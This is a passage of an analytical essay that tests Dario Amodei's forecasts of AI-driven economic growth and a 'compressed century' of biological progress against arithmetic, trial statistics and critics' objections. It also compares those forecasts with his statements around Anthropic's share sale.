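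Forecasts from this model vary widely. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites the model's forecast that output will be 4% higher by 2040, which adds less than 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. But in the fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The blogger himself expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Much of the dispute is about how soon AI will take over the remaining tasks, which a theory of weak links can't settle by itself.

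A weak link is easier to strengthen if it consists of human labour, because workers freed from other tasks can be retrained for it. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei describes a job in which machines do 90% of the work. People can then do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, so output rises tenfold. But retrained workers can't substitute for mice in an experiment, and adding staff doesn't make a laboratory culture grow faster.

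Returns to intelligence can fall even when nobody has to wait for an experiment. In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) take up Amodei's phrase and ask which questions a manager should give to geniuses. They place all questions along a line with one known answer in the middle. Routine workers extrapolate from the known answer, so their work on a question at distance *d* is worth 1 − *d*/*q*, and they can't help beyond distance *q*. A genius works out any answer afresh, at a cost that grows with the square of the distance, so their work is worth 1 − η*d*², where η scales the cost.

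Suppose that *q* is 0.3 and η is 2. Next to the known answer, a genius adds almost nothing, because a routine worker does nearly as well. At a distance of 0.3, where routine workers give up, a genius adds 0.82. At a distance of 0.5, the far end of the line, a genius adds 0.5. A manager with few geniuses should send them to questions just beyond the reach of routine workers. As AI makes geniuses plentiful, they also take over the easier questions, where each one adds less and less.

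However, Agrawal and colleagues model new knowledge as "ephemeral", so answering one question never makes the next one easier. In science it often does, so their model probably understates what a lasting supply of geniuses could achieve.

A good answer also has to work in practice. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes a warning from Agrawal and Gans that an AI's solution may look persuasive on paper and then fail because of poor data, governance or human factors. Firms would have to find out whether a solution works through pilots and audits, and the firm's own pace would limit how quickly these get done.

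### Tyler Cowen's objection

The economist Tyler Cowen agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because he considers human imperfections and current institutional and legal constraints more binding than Amodei does. He gives this view in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, a short reply on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes.

Amodei partly anticipated this objection in footnote 6 of the essay, where he names Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias as careful thinkers who have raised the concern that extra intelligence might add very little. He calls the concern serious and "not crazy", but doubts that either man fully holds that view. Cowen's reply suggests Amodei was right about him, since Cowen predicts slower progress rather than hardly any. The two disagree about how fast progress will be, but Cowen gives no figure to show by how much.

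Amodei gives Cowen's side more weight in his later essays. In January 2026 he wrote that AI adoption will take years in some places, and that many social effects may arrive a few years after the technology. By June, he was warning that large numbers of AI-designed drugs could overload the agencies that approve them.

Amodei still thinks companies can get around slow adopters, because startups will either help established firms use AI or take their customers. That is plausible for an insurer or a software company, but much less so for a court or a drug regulator, which no startup can replace. Another country could approve drugs faster, as he hopes, but a patient at home might still have to wait for the local agency.

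### AI that builds better AI

In footnote 10 of the 2024 essay, Amodei writes that he thinks powerful AI will probably help to create even more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people might imagine. He expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly, but inputs other than intelligence to limit what it can achieve.

The speed-up formula supports him if the waiting time stays fixed. For the project with 30% waiting, making the AI 1,000 times as fast as humans instead of 100 times increases the total speed-up by only about 2%. This argument doesn't require a ceiling on intelligence. Noahpinion discusses a separate conjecture that intelligence has a ceiling, and that improving it is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller.

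The January 2026 essay emphasizes self-improvement much more. Amodei wrote that the feedback loop was "gathering steam" month by month, and that AI might be only one to two years from building its successor autonomously. The following month he described to Patel a gradual climb in which a productivity gain of 10% becomes 20%, then 25%, then 40%, as AI removes the remaining obstacles. By the speed-up formula, a company would gain 20% if AI did a sixth of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged.

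Footnote 10 and the January essay are consistent, because the footnote is about progress outside AI and the essay is about progress within it. AI research is unusually easy to speed up, since most of its experiments run on computers rather than on living things. But a training run can still take months, and Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that a millionfold increase in agents writing software would soon run into shortages of hardware and energy.

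The footnote is harder to reconcile with the June 2026 essay, where Amodei writes that AI's ability to build better AI "may supercharge" economic growth, since most of the economy lies outside AI. The footnote also fits awkwardly with his view that intelligence gradually works around its limits. If a smarter AI cut the unavoidable waiting from 30% to 10% of the original project, the speed-up at *k* = 100 would rise from about 3 to about 9.

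One LessWrong reader complained that Amodei seemed to assume a million AIs slightly smarter than the smartest humans for five to ten years, without explaining why progress would stop there. Another suggested that humanlike robots could speed up real-world experiments at least tenfold. An Anthropic employee replied that humanity probably doesn't want change to go that fast, and Amodei does write that his forecast is close to the limit of what society can absorb. But if that is what slows progress, somebody has to enforce the slower pace, and one reader doubted that countries would coordinate well enough to hold back such a valuable technology.

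Footnote 10 is therefore most convincing for the first year or two after powerful AI arrives, when the laboratories, factories and laws would be much the same as now. It is less convincing towards the end of the decade, especially if better AI has produced better robots and instruments by then.

### Economic growth in poor countries

Amodei is less confident that AI can speed up economic development than that it can invent technologies, because human constraints and complexity matter more in development. Corruption keeps countries poor, and poverty leads to more corruption. He doubts an AI could plan a whole economy, which he compares to a chaotic system, and he doesn't think governments should let it try.

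Amodei sees a precedent for rapid growth in East Asia, where several economies grew by about 10% a year in the late 20th century after officials made a few good decisions, such as promoting exports. Countries with AI advisers might match or exceed that rate. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is growth of 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He stresses that this won't happen by default. A finance minister with a superb AI adviser would still need colleagues who wanted the reforms and officials who carried them out honestly.

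Amodei writes that growth at this rate would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. He puts the region's current income at about $2,000 per person, and China's is roughly $13,000. If the region's income per person grew by 20% a year, it would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so it would be close to China's current level only after ten years. If total output grew by 20% a year and the population by 2.5%, income per person would be about $9,700 after ten years.

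He also claims that much of the rest of the developing world would pass the current American level, which he puts at about $75,000 per person. To do that in ten years, a country would have to start at about $12,000. China is near that starting point, but India is far below it.

In January 2026 Amodei recalled the earlier essay as suggesting that sustained growth of 10 to 20% a year "may be possible", without mentioning poor countries or a dream scenario. This is a much bolder claim, because a poor country can grow quickly by adopting machines and methods that already exist, while the richest countries have to wait for new ones. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that growth in income per person in the leading economies has been constant for 150 years. He defines "explosive growth" as growth in the world economy of more than 30% a year, so even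 Amodei's upper figure falls short.

Growth of 20% a year would still be extraordinary, because the economy would double in less than four years. Power stations, ports and housing would have to expand at roughly the same rate unless most of the growth came from software and services.

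## The claim of a century of biology in a decade

Amodei's best-known forecast is that powerful AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress into 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". The 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives, so if it arrived at the end of 2027, they would end between late 2032 and late 2037.

His argument has five steps: AI would do a biologist's whole job, a few discoveries drive most progress, those discoveries depend on talent, many of them can proceed at once, and clinical trials go quickly when a treatment works very well.

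### A virtual biologist

Amodei concedes that the mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists who moved into biology over the past 30 years did not transform it as people had hoped. Many biologists therefore expect AI to improve the analysis of their data but not its quantity or quality. Amodei thinks they have the wrong picture of AI, because he means a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs robots or human staff to run them as the head of a laboratory does, and invents new ways to measure things.

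Niko McCarty, a founding editor of Asimov Press, replied to the essay within weeks. He shares Amodei's hopes but doubts that biologists could use such an AI to its full potential today, because they lack the high-quality data to train it and their experiments are slow. Cloning a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. Biologists also can't tell whether a plant gene will work in a bacterium without trying it.

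McCarty also quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse. His London laboratory spent six months working out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaching from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. A robot could have caught the problem only if it had detected an unexpected oily film.

A powerful AI might have found the leak in a week if someone had installed a good camera for it. McCarty's objection is strongest for the first few years, before a virtual biologist has time to build the instruments it needs. McCarty expects AI to help remove these obstacles sooner.

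Anthropic's own laboratory, which it set up after forming a biology research group in spring 2026, has produced some evidence for the claim. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude found an unknown enzyme system beside a series of repeated DNA sequences, with only high-level direction from Anthropic's scientists. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. About 950 AI agents searched a huge DNA database to find the new system, according to *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026). Anthropic's experts don't know what the system does, so it may have no use. The work supports Amodei on searching data and forming hypotheses, the parts of biology that need the least waiting.

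### A few discoveries and the people who make them

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that together these arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools or techniques. His examples include CRISPR, genome sequencing, better microscopes, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells and reprogram them to attack cancer. A good tool helps thousands of laboratories at once. Taq polymerase, an enzyme from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring, became the basis of PCR, the DNA-copying method behind much of modern diagnostics.

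He gives no source for either number, and the second matters a good deal. Suppose that major discoveries drive exactly half of progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half keeps its old pace. Total progress is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as fast as before, so ten years bring 55 years of progress instead of 100.

Amodei avoids this result by assuming that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries, but it often follows slowly. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could program CRISPR to cut DNA at a chosen place, and regulators approved the first medicine based on it in late 2023. That gap of eleven years is longer than the whole period Amodei's prediction covers. For his prediction to hold, AI would have to speed up the development of treatments about as much as the discovery of tools.

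Amodei next argues that major discoveries depend on talent. He points out that a tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck or long random searches. Frederick Sanger, for example, won one Nobel Prize for working out the structure of proteins and another for a method of sequencing DNA. But success also brings scientists money, equipment and the best students, which may contribute to their later discoveries.

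Amodei adds that many successful projects were cheap or were afterthoughts that few people believed in. This is weaker evidence, because people remember the cheap projects that worked. Without knowing how many equally cheap and clever projects failed, it is hard to say how much ingenuity contributed.

His best example is the delay over CRISPR. He writes that scientists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Better thinking alone might have saved only about five of those years. Researchers in Japan noticed the odd repeats in 1987, but biologists worked out only between 2005 and 2007 that bacteria use them as an immune system. They first had to recognise that the DNA between the repeats came from viruses. That required a large collection of sequenced viruses, so a genius in 1990 would have had very little evidence to work from.

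Claude's enzyme system is roughly where CRISPR was in 1987, a strange pattern with no known function. AI agents can now find such patterns quickly, but we don't yet know how much faster they can turn one into a useful tool.

### Parallel discoveries and the tenfold estimate

Adding geniuses helps most when they can work on separate discoveries at the same time. Amodei thinks many and perhaps most discoveries are independent enough for this, though he accepts that some depend on earlier ones. One team can design a microscope while another works on a cell therapy. From his experience as a biologist, he believes that scientists who were better at connecting what is already known could make hundreds of major discoveries.

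His proof of principle is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, although he notes that it is a narrow tool. But it also shows that a discovery can depend on decades of data even when it doesn't have to wait for any other breakthrough of its day. AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over about 50 years, so it could not have succeeded in 1990 however clever its designers were.

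Even the supplies for parallel experiments can be expensive. McCarty puts the price of synthetic DNA at about $0.10 per base, or letter, and writes that it has not fallen since 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 bases, so the DNA for one new design costs about $300. If an AI tested a million such designs, the DNA would cost about $300 million, not counting the cost of growing cells.

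Amodei guesses that powerful AI could speed up biological discovery at least tenfold. If one major discovery a year became ten, 5 to 10 years would bring the 50 to 100 discoveries that would otherwise take 50 to 100 years. His argument gives no specific reason for choosing ten rather than five or thirty.

Amodei is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year, because too many things would have to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of expensive laboratories. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is at least as fast on average. The two views are consistent if the main obstacle is a fixed delay at the start. Suppose progress runs at its normal pace for 18 months, while people build equipment and finish the first rounds of experiments, and then becomes 100 times faster. The world would make one year of progress in the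 first year and about 850 years of progress in the first ten.

A delay at the start also weakens the five-year version of Amodei's forecast. If progress stays at its normal rate for two years and then becomes ten times faster, the first five years bring only 32 years' worth of normal progress, while ten years bring 82.

### Clinical trials

A new drug normally goes through three phases of testing in people. Phase 1 tests safety in a small group, Phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a large group. Amodei thinks bureaucracy causes some of the delay in these trials, but that much of the rest comes from having to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. He writes that the average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects.

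The statistics support him. By a common rule of thumb, each of the two groups in a trial needs about 16/*d*² patients, where *d* is the size of the drug's effect relative to the normal variation between patients. A trial of a weak drug (*d* = 0.2) therefore needs 400 patients in each group, while a trial of a very strong one (*d* = 1) needs 16.

Stronger drugs would also ease the shortage of trial patients. Suppose 200 people with a rare cancer volunteer for trials each year. Researchers would need four years to fill one trial of the weak drug, but could fill six trials of strong drugs in one year. If AI produced ten times as many weak drugs, most of them would have to wait for patients.

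Testing a drug's safety still requires many patients. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works. Doctors may accept the uncertainty of a smaller trial for a drug that treats a fatal cancer, but they probably shouldn't for a pill that healthy people take for decades to prevent Alzheimer's.

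Amodei gives the mRNA vaccines for COVID as an example of fast trials. Regulators cleared the vaccines in nine months, and he argues that two would have been enough. The vaccines worked extremely well, but other things also sped up the trials. Scientists already knew from related viruses which protein to target. Governments paid for doses in advance, and companies overlapped the trial phases and built up production before they had results.

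The virus was also widespread. The main trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine had about 43,000 participants. Within four months, 170 of them had caught COVID, 162 of whom had received the placebo, which was enough to show that the vaccine worked. If the virus had been ten times rarer, the researchers would have needed about ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long. A two-month trial would also have been too short to meet the safety rules, because American regulators wanted about two months of follow-up after the second dose, which came three weeks after the first.

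Alzheimer's, by contrast, develops over decades, so a trial of a preventive drug in healthy people would take years even if the drug worked perfectly, unless doctors could measure a reliable early sign of the disease instead. Amodei's forecast allows about one year for a drug from start to finish, and "a few tries", so a preventive drug would fit it only if researchers found such a sign first.

Amodei hopes that AI will produce better animal and cell models, or even simulations, so that fewer drugs fail in people. Current models have a lot of room for improvement. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London suffered organ failure after receiving an antibody called TGN1412, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated. But researchers can only test a new model by comparing its predictions with human results, so the first better models would still have to wait for trials.

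Drug developers disagree about where the main obstacle lies. In *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, Greka (2026) places it near the beginning, in choosing the target (the molecule in the body that a drug should act on). Derek Lowe, a chemist who has long blogged about the drug industry, doubts that any AI system is useful for choosing targets, according to the essay *Machine brains and their discontents*. In Microsoft's *How AI will accelerate biomedical research and discovery*, Daphne Koller says AI is useful for this, though she has a commercial interest because her company, Insitro, uses machine learning to find targets for diseases such as ALS.

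In Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development*, a speaker who chose to work on machine learning closer to the clinical stage argues that the drug industry rarely runs short of interesting ideas but can't afford to test them all. This is the most serious objection to Amodei's forecast, because a tenfold increase in ideas would mainly lengthen the list of untested ones. Amodei can answer it only if AI's ideas are much better than the existing ones, so that more drugs succeed and their trials can be small.

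A commenter at Asimov Press thought the slowness of current trials was not very relevant to a scenario in which a century of progress happens in 5 to 10 years. But the commenter assumes what Amodei has to show, because much of a century of medical progress would have to go through trials.

### Cancer and lifespan

Amodei writes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for the last few decades, which puts human science alone on track to eliminate most cancer in the 21st century. He suggests that AI could reduce both cancer deaths and new cases by 95% or more.

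If the death rate falls by 2% a year, after 100 years it will be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, of its starting level. That is a fall of 87%, which does count as "most". Fifty years of progress, the lower end of Amodei's forecast, would bring a fall of only 64%. His figure of 95% would take about 148 years at this rate, longer than the century of progress he forecasts. With a steady fall of 3% a year, it would take about 98 years.

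The trend also concerns deaths, whereas his forecast covers new cases too. Better treatment can reduce deaths without preventing cancer. Amodei mentions drugs that would stop tumours at a very early stage, but he cites no trend in new cases to extrapolate. He also expects some rare and difficult cancers to persist.

His forecast for lifespan is bolder. He considers another doubling, to 150, "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century. He acknowledges that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood, and that slowing ageing is a different task.

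An adult's yearly risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so halving that risk at every age adds only about eight years of life. Adding 75 years in this way would mean halving it more than nine times, to less than a five-hundredth of its present level. Curing one disease after another is unlikely to achieve that. People would have to age more slowly. As evidence that this is possible, Amodei cites drugs that have extended the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and turtles that live for 200 years.

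Nobody could confirm within a decade that the human lifespan had doubled, because a person who started treatment at 75 would be only 85 at the end. Amodei admits in footnote 18 that lifespan might have doubled by then without anyone knowing it. He thinks researchers most need reliable biological markers of ageing, so that they can judge a drug in months or years. But proving that a marker predicts a much longer life still requires waiting to see who lives longer.

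### Amodei's forecasts during the share sale

On 23 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced the enzyme discovery, Amodei predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, 2026). The Chinese outlet 界面新闻 (Jiemian News) reported that he made this conditional on AI being applied at every stage of biomedical research and development (*Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”*, 2026).

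In November, when he was selling shares, Amodei said in a video for investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Can AI cure cancer?*. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years is impossible.

The video's forecast is stronger than the essay's in two ways. As EconoTimes noted in *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026), the essay's period starts only when powerful AI arrives. By Amodei's dates from June 2026, that period would end between mid-2032 and mid-2038, so "less than a decade" fits only part of that range. Amodei was also more modest about particular diseases in the essay. He expected AI to prevent Alzheimer's but warned that existing damage might be very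 hard to reverse, and for heart disease he promised improved treatment.

Anthropic's written statements were more careful. In a letter to investors accompanying Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders wrote that AI would speed up medicine, "potentially curing" major diseases. According to Constantin, they also wrote that Anthropic's work can cut the time for writing a clinical trial report "from months to minutes". That saves time, but it doesn't shorten the months or years spent following patients.

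Amodei was not consistent that month. He also gave a looser range of "five, ten, fifteen" years, and after the shares began trading he said that trials "will still take time". Both remarks are closer to the essay than the video is. *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* (Singh, 2026) describes how he spoke at the stock market debut on 19 November about a treatment that came too late for his father.

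Anthropic's share sale was the biggest ever, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), and curing disease was part of the case for buying. *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* (CBS News, 2026) described curing disease as the company's plan to sustain growth and make profits. In August, Amodei had said that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered (Constantin, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, 2026).

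In the 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", or promoting what you have a financial stake in. His stake doesn't make the forecast false, and he had published most of it two years before the sale. But investors who saw only the video heard the boldest version of the forecast, which left out the condition that powerful AI must come first.
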